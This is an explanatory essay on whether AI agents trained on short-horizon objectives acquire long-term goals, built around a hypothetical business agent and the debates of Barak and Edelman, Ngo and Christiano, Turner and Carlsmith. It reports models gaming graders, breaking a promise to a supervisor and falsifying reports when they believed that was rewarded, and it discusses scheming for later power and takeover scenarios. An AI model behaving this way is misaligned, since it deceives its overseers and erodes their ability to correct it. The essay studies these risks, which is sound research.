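# Inferring the long-term goals of AI systems from short-term training objectives

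## Training objectives, time horizons and learned goals

Developers train AI systems on objectives they can measure within seconds, hours or days, such as whether a model predicted the next word of a text, a program passed its tests, or a customer liked an answer. People then use the trained systems for much longer, sometimes in companies that plan years ahead. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, ask what goals a system will pursue over that longer period. One common way to answer is to assume that it will keep pursuing its training objective. On that assumption, a system rewarded in training for a month's profit will seek profit over years.

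Suppose a company trains an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account and a bank account, on business tasks that last at most 30 days. Each task starts with a small simulated firm and some cash, and ends with a score for profit. The company then puts the agent in charge of a real business for years, much longer than any of its training tasks lasted.

Real projects already come close to this. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and the final bank balance is the score. Andon Labs also opened a real shop with an AI manager in April 2026, as Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*.

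### Prediction and reinforcement

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training usually begins with prediction. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 yields a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 yields a loss of about 4.6. The program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text.

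The loss is a *training objective*, the quantity that training changes the system to improve. It covers a single token, and Barak and Edelman treat it as the standard case of a short-term objective in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. A model trained on a short-term objective can still learn about long periods. One commenter on the essay pointed out that text about mortgages, wars and careers contains information about decades, and that a model that predicts such text well has learned much of it.

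After training a model on prediction, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and the training program receives a score for the model's performance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that developers would build much more capable systems in these two stages and, for simplicity, that training stops before deployment. The business agent fits this last assumption because its weights stay fixed once it takes over the real firm, though it can still keep notes.

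In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that turns what has happened so far into the next action. For a language model, it is the network with its current weights. The *environment* is whatever the actions affect, such as a simulated firm or a folder of code. An *episode* is one training attempt, from its start to its last reward. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how these fit together in a current toolkit. A program starts an episode, submits actions and receives results. The person who writes the environment defines the task and the feedback, and so chooses the reward and writes it into code. The training program uses the reward to adjust the weights, and the model need not receive anything.

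*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for long tasks at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. One set of tasks requires the model to build a whole software project from a written description. The model makes 16 independent attempts at each description. A separate model scores the code from each attempt using independently written tests, and unfinished work can still earn a score when time runs out. The training program compares each attempt's score with those of the other 15, then makes the outputs in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Each attempt involves hundreds of steps but receives only one score, so the program does not separately assess which steps helped.

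Those attempts averaged 1.93 hours with a 122-billion-weight model. With Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-weight flagship, the longest of the 16 attempts lasted four hours or more on 61.1% of the tasks. Agents run for longer in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a November 2026 model, says the model can pursue loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series from a nonprofit evaluator, measures tasks by how long they take people. The two companies' figures describe different models, so they do not measure the gap between training and use for either one, but the invented agent's 30-day training tasks would be far longer than Alibaba's.

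### How far ahead an objective reaches

An episode can contain many rewards, and the training objective has to combine them. The usual method is *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the total that training tries to raise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₃ the reward three steps later. A reward k steps away has the weight γᵏ. All the weights together add up to 1/(1−γ), a figure that researchers call the *effective horizon*, because the total is as large as if that many steps counted in full and the rest counted for nothing.

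With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the weight of rewards declines gradually rather than dropping to zero at that point. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, while one 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, too little to matter unless the reward is enormous. With γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, more than eight thousand times its weight with γ = 0.99.

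A discount factor applies per step, so an outsider can infer little from it without knowing how long a step lasts. If the business agent makes one decision a day, 100 steps cover more than three months, but if each step is a one-minute use of a tool, they cover less than two hours.

The end of the episode is a harder limit. Suppose the business agent makes one decision a day and its developers set γ at 0.99. Profit on day 30 still counts about three quarters as much as profit on day 1. Profit on day 31 counts for nothing, because the attempt is over and no further reward arrives. In the scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, the end of the attempt does all the limiting: every stretch of an attempt that the program selects for training inherits the same relative score, so an early command counts as much as a late one. (Training can sometimes punish neglect of consequences beyond the nominal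 end, a complication behind the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term "incentivised episode".)

These calculations describe the horizon of the training objective, which is how far ahead consequences count towards the score. The horizon over which consequences affect the trained agent's choices may differ, and we can determine it only by examining the agent.

### Objective, goal and purpose

Barak and Edelman separate the objective that developers use in training from the goals that a system appears to follow once it is in use. People easily confuse both with the purpose of the larger system that the model is part of. The San Francisco shop has all three. Its manager runs on a model whose developer trained it to predict text and earn rewards. The manager appears to be trying to run a shop, since it has staff, writes rules for them and has dismissed someone. Barmann judges that the shop itself has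 no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it. Someone who asks what the AI "is trying to do" could get any of these as the answer.

The three can also have different time horizons. The discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay includes an example of a company that wants to maximise its profit a decade from now. Its leaders give the software developers targets that are quick to check, such as how fast the website responds or how many people click on the advertisements. AI systems in those jobs could contribute to a ten-year plan while caring about nothing beyond the next measurement. In principle, a firm that plans only one quarter ahead could also use a system with a much longer-term goal.

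Barak and Edelman define a goal in terms of behaviour. An agent has the goal X if, looking back over everything it did, "the most parsimonious explanation" is that it was attempting to achieve X, subject to other aims and constraints. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess by reinforcement learning. Experts often cannot see the point of one of its moves when it makes it, but by the end of the game they can often say what the move was for. Here, *learned goal* likewise means the outcome whose pursuit best explains a trained system's behaviour.

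Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. Call the record of behaviour τ. One works out how probable τ would be if the system were optimising some reward function R, averaged over many candidates for R. One then works out how probable τ would be if the system were a mere "device", a policy that optimises nothing. If the first number is larger, the system counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule ranks the candidate goals:

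P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

The first factor on the right measures how well the goal R predicts the behaviour. The second is how plausible R is before anyone has observed the system, and it would include any preference for simple explanations. The result is a ranking of goals, and several may be nearly tied for first. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities explicitly in a small grid world, but for large models the definition is more a standard for reasoning than a procedure.

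An AI system's behaviour over a short period can be consistent with more than one goal, as a recent experiment shows. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 for every business, and that all fifteen lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made eleven sales in total and lost about $200 each. Astra's behaviour over the 77 hours could be a poor attempt to make a profit or a successful attempt to avoid expense. The period was also too short to distinguish a bad business from a sound one that had just paid its starting costs.

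Even a long record of a system's behaviour doesn't show how the system works internally. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, the *internally represented goal*. A policy has one if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. An agent called PlaNet does something close to this explicitly. It has one learned component that estimates the current state of the world, another that predicts what would follow from an action, and a third that predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions and uses these components to compare them. A single large network has no such labelled components. It might contain unlabelled ones that serve the same functions, or it might contain many habits that happened to score well. Ngo and colleagues called the extent of such hidden planning an important open question.

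During training, a business agent that foresees bankruptcy and steers away from it may act for 30 days exactly like one that habitually cuts orders whenever cash runs low. Under the behavioural definition, both have the same learned goal. But they could act differently in the second year, when staying solvent may require the firm to borrow and order more.

### New situations and two kinds of failure

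The second year is a problem because the training data did not represent it. A *distribution* is the range of situations a system meets and how often each occurs. The distribution in deployment may differ from the one in training, which is called *distribution shift*. A situation unlike those the training data came from is *out of distribution*. Langosco and colleagues note that in many applications nobody can collect training data distributed exactly like the situations the system will meet.

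Some of the shift comes from outside, such as a recession or a new competitor, but the agent also causes some of it. By month 14 it works with suppliers it chose, debts it took on and notes it wrote, which add up to more history than any 30-day task gave it. This accumulated situation may be unfamiliar even if each day's work is not. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a consistent finding by Romain Froger and colleagues that AI agents were less reliable in continuous sessions than standard tests suggest, because those tests reset the environment after every task. Training on sequences of tasks helped, which suggests that the lack of history in earlier training was at least part of the problem.

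A system can fail in a new situation because it lacks the skill to handle it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote itself. Forgetting the policy seems to be a failure of skill, since nothing about it suggests that the manager had a different goal.

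A system can also remain competent in new situations but pursue an unintended goal that had earned high reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In their best-known example, a video-game agent kept running to the end of the level after the experimenters had moved the coin it was supposed to collect.

The business agent could fail in either way. If it loses track of its contracts in its second year and pays a supplier twice, that is a failure of skill. But it might keep perfect books and still put off repairs and sell stock too cheaply every month so that the bank balance peaks on the thirtieth day. It would then be skilfully pursuing something that scored well in training but that its owners never wanted. Either failure could bankrupt the firm, and an owner who saw only the yearly result could not tell which one had occurred.

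Langosco and colleagues argue that a failure of goal may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable agent only causes accidents. Those accidents can still be serious, for example when the agent controls a bank account. The stronger reason to distinguish the two failures is that they need different fixes. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions lead to and another that estimates how much reward they bring. Better predictions would make failures of capability rarer. But if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

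## The argument from short-term training to long-term goals

The forecast that an agent rewarded for a month's profit will seek profit over years combines several assumptions. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Developers train the system on an objective that they measure over a short span.
2. After training, the system behaves as if it were pursuing that objective.
3. In deployment, the system acts over a much longer span.
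4. Its pursuit of the objective extends to the longer span in a regular way.
5. Therefore, the system's long-run goal is the training objective stretched over time.

More than one way of continuing the training behaviour counts as "regular". Suppose the business agent really did pursue 30-day profit in training and now runs a firm for ten years. It might maximise total profit over the ten years, maximise profit in each successive 30-day period and neglect the machinery each time, or work towards day 30 and have no particular aim on day 31. The conclusion follows only if the agent aims at ten-year profit, so someone can accept the first three premises and still conclude that short-term training produces short-term goals.

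### The case for short-term goals

Barak and Edelman drew that conclusion in 2022, while arguing against a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. They think the scenario requires that, in several key domains, only systems with long-term goals will be powerful. They count a goal as long-term if it takes planning over large scales of time, complexity and numbers of other agents. For example, picking stocks today to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, while finding a strategy to maximise a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one.

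Their Claim 5 is that there will be powerful AI systems whose training objective depends only on a relatively short span of outputs. They base it on a difficulty in reinforcement learning. If every step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward at the end shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end per step, an agent gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, so almost every long attempt ends without a useful signal.

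They also doubt that learning on the job would change a system much after training. A worker takes in perhaps 2 million tokens of text a year, while they expected future systems to train on about a trillion. That is 500,000 years of a worker's reading (the essay gives 5 million, apparently an arithmetic error).

According to Claim 6, a long-term goal will *necessarily* emerge from a short-term objective only if the goal is correlated with the objective or causally related to it. The reason given is that one can model a trained system as a maximiser of whatever it was trained on.

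Barak and Edelman illustrate this with an AI software developer. In training, it receives a task specified by tests, writes code, and earns a reward if the code passes. In deployment, it also writes the tests for its own future work. They see no reason to worry that it would write a faulty test, accepting a low score on the current task in order to collect easy rewards on all the later ones, because training maximised the reward for each task separately rather than a sum of rewards over tasks that the system had set for itself.

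Barak and Edelman's other example is a language model that prints the word "blah" without end. The first few repetitions are very unlikely, so their loss is high, but after ten or so the next "blah" is almost certain. Suppose ordinary text has an average loss of 3 per token, while the first ten "blah"s have a loss of 10 each and every later one has a loss of 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the total loss would be about 3,000 for ordinary text and about 110 for the repetition. A model that minimized the total loss on its own output would therefore start repeating itself. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they had in mind, did not do this. Its training had rewarded it for predicting text written by people, one token at a time.

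These examples are good evidence that a system does not sacrifice one reward for later ones just because it can in deployment, but they don't show that short-term training cannot produce a long-term goal. Claim 6 is about what must happen in every powerful system, because the disputed scenario requires it, while the owner of a single business agent needs to know about that one agent. The condition in Claim 6 is also easy to meet. A firm that will be profitable over ten years is often profitable this month, so the goal of ten-year profit is correlated with the objective of 30-day profit.

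Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", but they acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce such goals. They expect preventing this to be easier than giving the right goals to a system built to care about the long term.

### Longer episodes since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. It is now a major part of training, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as scaling it up massively. At Alibaba, attempts of nearly two hours still produced scores that the training program could use, partly because unfinished work could earn some of the score. Dead ends have been less of an obstacle than the exponential calculation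 suggests. But a few hours is still very short compared with a decade, so Claim 5 holds in the sense that matters here, which is that developers still train powerful systems on objectives that cover much less time than the systems are used for.

The two examples have aged less well. In prediction training, sacrificing one token for the next can never pay, because the text is fixed and the model's guess about one word does not change the word after it. In a reinforcement learning episode, the model's early actions do change what it faces later, and a single score may cover everything. Training then reinforces early sacrifices that pay off before the end. If a coding agent wrote its own tests in the first hour of an episode and ran its code against them in the second, a faulty test would earn it reward. (The tests at Alibaba were independently written, which closes off that particular trick.)

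Barak and Edelman's reasoning therefore applies to trades between episodes, so it rules out less when episodes are longer. In a 30-day simulation of a firm, the business agent can learn to spend its cash in the first week to have more to sell in the fourth. Their argument would still imply that the agent won't give up profit this month for profit next year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned even that in a comment on the essay. He argued that developers who punish cheating they discover late may train a system to care about later consequences. Carlsmith has analysed when training creates such an incentive.

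### Ngo and Christiano on longer horizons

Christiano had an earlier exchange with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, about what happens when a model trained on short tasks takes on long ones. Christiano had warned that society might gradually come under the control of AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes instead of actual crimes. Ngo replied that nobody can train a system by trial and error on tasks whose results take years to arrive, so developers would have to teach good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the system to apply it to longer tasks. He argued that a system that understands the world well enough to do that has no obvious reason to prefer easily measured goals.

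Christiano agreed that the transfer was the key point. He listed five ways in which a model could go from planning over 100 days to planning over 10,000:

- The model gathers money and other flexible forms of influence today, and tomorrow follows its plan for the remaining 99 days. The same first move works when 9,999 days remain.
- The model has learned to predict a short way ahead, and applies that predictor again and again to look further.
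- The model works out by deduction which actions are good over 100 days, and the same kind of reasoning from facts about the world works for 10,000.
- The model has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours, and so on up to weeks, and it applies the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years.
- The model reasons in some way that is hard to describe. Developers train it on tasks of 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes, and each increase eliminates ways of reasoning that fail at the new length. The ones that survive are those that extend.

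These routes could mainly extend a model's *skill* at planning. Christiano also claimed that many models that extended in these ways would pursue goals closely related to the ones they pursued over short horizons. Premise 4 depends on this further claim about goals, because a business agent could learn to plan ten years ahead and use the skill for whatever its owner asked, without having ten-year profit as a goal.

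Ngo pointed out that a task often becomes a different task when it gets longer. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while doing it over a year might mean making new scientific discoveries. Reducing reported crime over 100 minutes likewise has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. Short tasks would therefore not give a model enough examples to learn what a goal like "reduce reports of crime" means over a decade. They could give it enough examples of following instructions, because that concept appears in nearly every task. Ngo concluded that models would come to do long tasks through a general motivation to follow instructions.

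Christiano thought training would fit another concept at least as well, namely doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two concepts lead to the same behavior almost everywhere in training, and where they differ, seeking high ratings scores better. Ngo answered that for most of training a model would be bad at fooling people and might not even have the concept of a reward, whereas it would be given the instructions directly. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them.

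Later evidence supports Christiano on this last point. Højmark and colleagues examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal concern with grading, the models reasoned explicitly about the automated process that scores their output.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about premise 1, that the training objective covers only a short span. Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to use in training from the slower, more expensive ones people use to judge a system after deployment. A model never trained on the more expensive measurements would have had little chance to learn to game them. Christiano expected developers to close much of that gap. He thought it realistic, for example, to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also noted that going from one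 second to one month already covers about six powers of ten, and going from one month to two years adds only about one more.

Christiano was much less confident that models could go from goals people can measure to goals they cannot, and wrote that this remains unclear even if models can go from short horizons to long ones. An accountant can measure a firm's profit in its tenth year the same way as in its first month, but no similar procedure measures whether the firm was good for its town. A model could therefore extend its pursuit of profit perfectly from short horizons to long ones and never acquire the goal its owners would have chosen on reflection.

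Neither claimed the matter was settled, and Christiano called the underlying questions wide open and empirical. He put the probability that people who really tried would get some favourable kind of generalisation, such as helpfulness, at roughly 25% to 75%. Both positions allow that behaviour may extend in a regular way, but they differ over whether obedience or the pursuit of high scores would extend. On Ngo's view, the business agent would follow the owner's instructions in its second year, even if these reduced profit. In Christiano's less favourable outcome, it would do what made the owner's measurements look good.

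### Broadly scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues developed the idea that goals may extend beyond training. They call a goal *broadly scoped* if it applies over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of tasks or in unprecedented situations. They expect such goals to arise mostly when a model encounters situations not covered by the data used in fine-tuning, the later stage of its training. They argue that a model that handles those situations well has probably learned robust high-level concepts, and that its goals are probably expressed in terms of those concepts.

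Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions in English and that then also followed instructions in French. This suggests that it had learned some general concept of obedience. A more advanced system might generalize in the same way, following instructions even when they required more time or more ambitious action than anything in its training. Ngo and colleagues also cite models that learned short versions of an algorithmic task and then solved versions with more steps. Adding numbers with more digits would be one such task. They compare both examples to human behaviour. People evolved and grew up seeking the approval of those around them, yet some seek the approval of strangers across the world or of generations not yet born.

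The French example is weaker evidence about longer time horizons than it appears, because a large language model will usually have seen plenty of French before fine-tuning and only had to connect a new habit to a language it already knew. The business agent may have read about long careers and old companies, but it has never run a firm for ten years. The algorithmic tasks do involve more steps than in training, but they have a single correct answer at every length, so they test whether a skill extends to longer problems and provide little evidence about goals. The human comparison does concern goals, but it is an analogy, and human goals come from evolution and culture as well as individual learning.

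Ngo and colleagues give two further arguments that do not depend on such leaps. The first is that developers may train systems directly on long tasks, such as running large organisations. The second is that a goal may be simpler for a network to represent without a time limit than with one.

If these arguments work, they support a version of premise 4 that does not lead to the conclusion. The goal that extended in InstructGPT was a learned one, something like following instructions, not the score its training program computed. Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn whatever goals are most consistently correlated with reward. One of their examples is acquiring resources, which helps with many tasks. A business agent that had learned to acquire resources might extend that goal, rather than its training objective, over ten years and keep buying property and equipment even when selling up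 would bring the owners more profit.

### Do trained systems pursue their training objective?

The argument for long-term goals and Barak and Edelman's argument for short-term ones both assume premise 2, that the system behaves as if it were pursuing its training objective. Barak and Edelman rely on it heavily, describing a trained system as "by default, a maximizer of the objective it was trained on". If the premise is false, neither argument supports its forecast.

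In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes this argument as it applies to reinforcement learning. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner argues that when the robot later learns that the button strengthens its behaviour, it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about buttons.

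Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. In the business agent's training, profit might come with a growing bank balance, busy customers and full shelves, and the agent could end up pursuing any of these.

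Turner later specified that his essay concerns "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly according to the rewards it earned. The Alibaba procedure belongs to this broad family, but agents such as PlaNet do not. Those agents choose plans by predicted reward, so it is natural to call reward their target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question prompted by Turner's essay, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

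Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument, one he left open in 2022. The imagined robot learns about the button late, after its habits have formed. A language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think from the start about what the grader rewards, and training can strengthen those thoughts when they lead to high scores. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisation more likely, although he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

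Højmark and colleagues tested for something close to it. Normally a model that serves the grader and a model that serves its developers act identically, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that each could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool.

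| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, describes the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The tendency also appeared in trivial matters of coding style, where it generally grew during training.

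This supports premise 2, but the evidence has limits. The models had received no safety training, and the growth over training varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

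A model that seeks the grader's approval is also a problem for premise 4. There may be no grader in deployment, and Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval the model was pursuing is then undefined. The business agent, for example, might have learned to do whatever the training program would score highly, but no program is scoring it in the firm's sixth year. The agent could imagine a grader, treat the owner as one, or fall back on other habits, and its training objective does not determine which.

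### The objective satisfaction assumption

A more general objection applies to every kind of machine learning. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, gave the name *objective satisfaction assumption* to the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f over all the situations it will meet after deployment, and let f̂ be the model that training actually produces. The assumption is that

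f̂ ∈ arg min L(f), over all possible functions f.

In words, no possible model would have a lower loss than the trained one. Maier and colleagues explain why this practically never holds. If f* is a model with the lowest possible loss, then

L(f̂) − L(f*) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

The approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. The estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample rather than the full range of situations in deployment. The optimisation error arises because training stops before reaching the best weights for that sample. Maier and colleagues treat all three as zero or more. The optimisation error can be negative, however, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better on new data than one that fits its training data perfectly. Their conclusion still holds,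 because the total cannot be negative and in practice is above zero.

For the business agent, the estimation error is the most troubling. A bigger network and more computation could reduce the other two errors, but neither would add a second year to the training data. Maier and colleagues make the related point that a finite sample changes the objective itself, whereas the other two errors only leave the model short of its best performance.

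Even if the assumption were true, it would not establish the argument's conclusion. A model that perfectly satisfied a loss covering 30 days of profit would be perfect at making profits over 30 days, but whether it also had the goal of making profits over ten years would still depend on premise 4.

### When an approximate match is enough

A defender of premise 2 can accept nearly all of this. Every image classifier violates the objective satisfaction assumption, but people can still predict that a good one will label most photographs of cats correctly. Maier and colleagues themselves write that a trained model is typically close to the best possible model on inputs that resemble its training data. The premise requires only that the system behave *as if* it pursued the objective, and an approximate match might be enough to predict its behavior.

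Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a framework that suits this reply. They define motivations by behaviour, much as Barak and Edelman define goals, and ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. In their example, a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and for getting a high score from another model. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests would earn a fairly high reward, but one motivated to pass the erroneous tests too, and to get a high score from the other model, would earn more, so training favours the second motivation. The framework therefore predicts some of the agent's faults from its training objective alone.

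The same framework shows where the approximation fails. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models probably never learn some kinds of cheating that would have raised their reward in training, because they never happened to try them. Predicting these models' behaviour from the objective would therefore overestimate how much they cheat. Mallen and Shlegeris also find that several different motivations can earn the maximum reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on their motivations.

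A small difference over a short span can also become a large one over a long span. Suppose the business agent puts off repairs in a way that costs the firm 0.1% of its value a day. After 30 days the loss is about 3%, which a small firm's normal fluctuations could easily hide. After ten years the firm would have lost about 97% of its value. An agent whose behaviour closely matches the objective in every training episode may still act very differently from what would best serve that objective over a decade. The reply therefore works for forecasts about situations like those in training, but the argument is about situations unlike them.

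### What would count against each premise

Anyone with access to the training code can check premise 1, that developers measure the objective over a short span. The premise would be false if developers also retrained the system in response to results that arrived months later, because the effective objective would cover a longer period than the one in the code. Premise 3, that the system acts over a much longer span in deployment, depends on the operator. It would fail for a business agent that started every task with no notes and no memory of the firm, because its year in charge would be a series of short, separate tasks.

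To test premise 2, a researcher has to put the system in a situation where pursuing the training objective would lead to different actions than pursuing its likely substitutes. One could give the business agent a simulated firm with faulty accounting software that records certain fake sales as profit. If the agent understood the fault and still didn't exploit it, that would be evidence against the claim that it pursues its measured objective. The result would hold only for the system tested, at that stage of training. In the o3 experiment, changing the model's belief about the grader altered the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points early in reinforcement learning and by 78 late in the same run.

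Premise 4 is also empirical, but only once someone defines a "regular" extension. A researcher could train copies of the business agent on tasks of 3, 10 and 30 days, then tell each copy that it will run a firm for 300 days. If the copies' goals extend to fill the time available, all of them should pay for repairs that take 100 days to recover their cost. If each copy keeps the horizon it was trained on, its bank balance should peak every 3, 10 or 30 days. Erratic behaviour unrelated to training length would count against both hypotheses, provided the researcher had first checked that the agents could plan 300 days ahead.

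The conclusion is inferred from the argument rather than assumed as a separate empirical claim, but it could be true even if the argument failed. An owner might tell the agent to maximise profit over ten years. An agent that had learned to follow instructions would then behave much like one whose goal was ten-year profit, until the owner decided to sell the firm or give the money away.

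## What training on short episodes rewards and leaves unpunished

The business agent's developers would say that its training episodes last 30 days, because each simulated firm runs for 30 days and then starts afresh. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode*, meaning any natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. The *incentivised episode* is the span after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. Carlsmith needs the distinction for his report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Only a system with a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about outcomes after the incentivised episode, would scheme in his sense.

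The two spans often coincide, since developers tend to reset the environment between episodes. The incentivised episode can never be longer than the training run. In Carlsmith's example, a run lasts from January to July 2023. No adjustment to the model depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long. Its actual length within that limit depends on the details of the training.

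The incentivised episode can be much shorter than the designers think. If the business agent acts once a minute and its discount factor is 0.99, a reward one day away counts about one two-millionth as much as an immediate one. Training would then hardly punish the agent for ignoring effects a day or more away, even though each task lasts 30 days.

The period over which training rewards a model's behavior can also be longer than one episode, if we call each token prediction an episode. A language model's internal calculations at one token remain available when it processes later ones. As Carlsmith points out, training therefore pushes the model to use its resources in ways that help with later predictions too.

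### Rewards that carry over between episodes

Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. An agent that always gave would earn far more over the whole run, but that alone does not show that training will teach it to give.

The simplest policy-gradient methods, by contrast, adjust Monday's choice according to Monday's reward. That reward includes any gift from Sunday, but the gift arrives whatever the agent does on Monday, so giving lowers Monday's reward by 1. The agent learns to take, and Carlsmith presumes it would do so even if it knew giving would increase later reward.

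Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this stops being true. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Causing such a change can improve an algorithm's performance, and they call the incentive to do so *hidden* if the algorithm learns as though the incentive did not exist. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

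| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the current reward counted, and a simple policy-gradient method almost never learned to cooperate.

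The next version of the experiment added population-based training, in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel. At regular intervals, a second program compares the copies' latest rewards and replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of copies from the best 20%. The reward was unchanged, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when the program compared them. The same thing happened in a prediction task, where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict next time.

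Cooperation appeared even when the program compared the copies after every step, so a longer time span does not explain all of it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributed, because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, which tends to make its current reward higher.

The same correlation can skew Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that tends to repeat its last choice mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0 and no second program, the Q-learning agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. In another set of five runs, which Carlsmith reprints, two agents learned to cooperate.

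In the simple tests, Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between separate environments at every step, so that a copy that cooperated passed the benefit to a rival. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, although it still reached 20% in small populations with very frequent comparisons.

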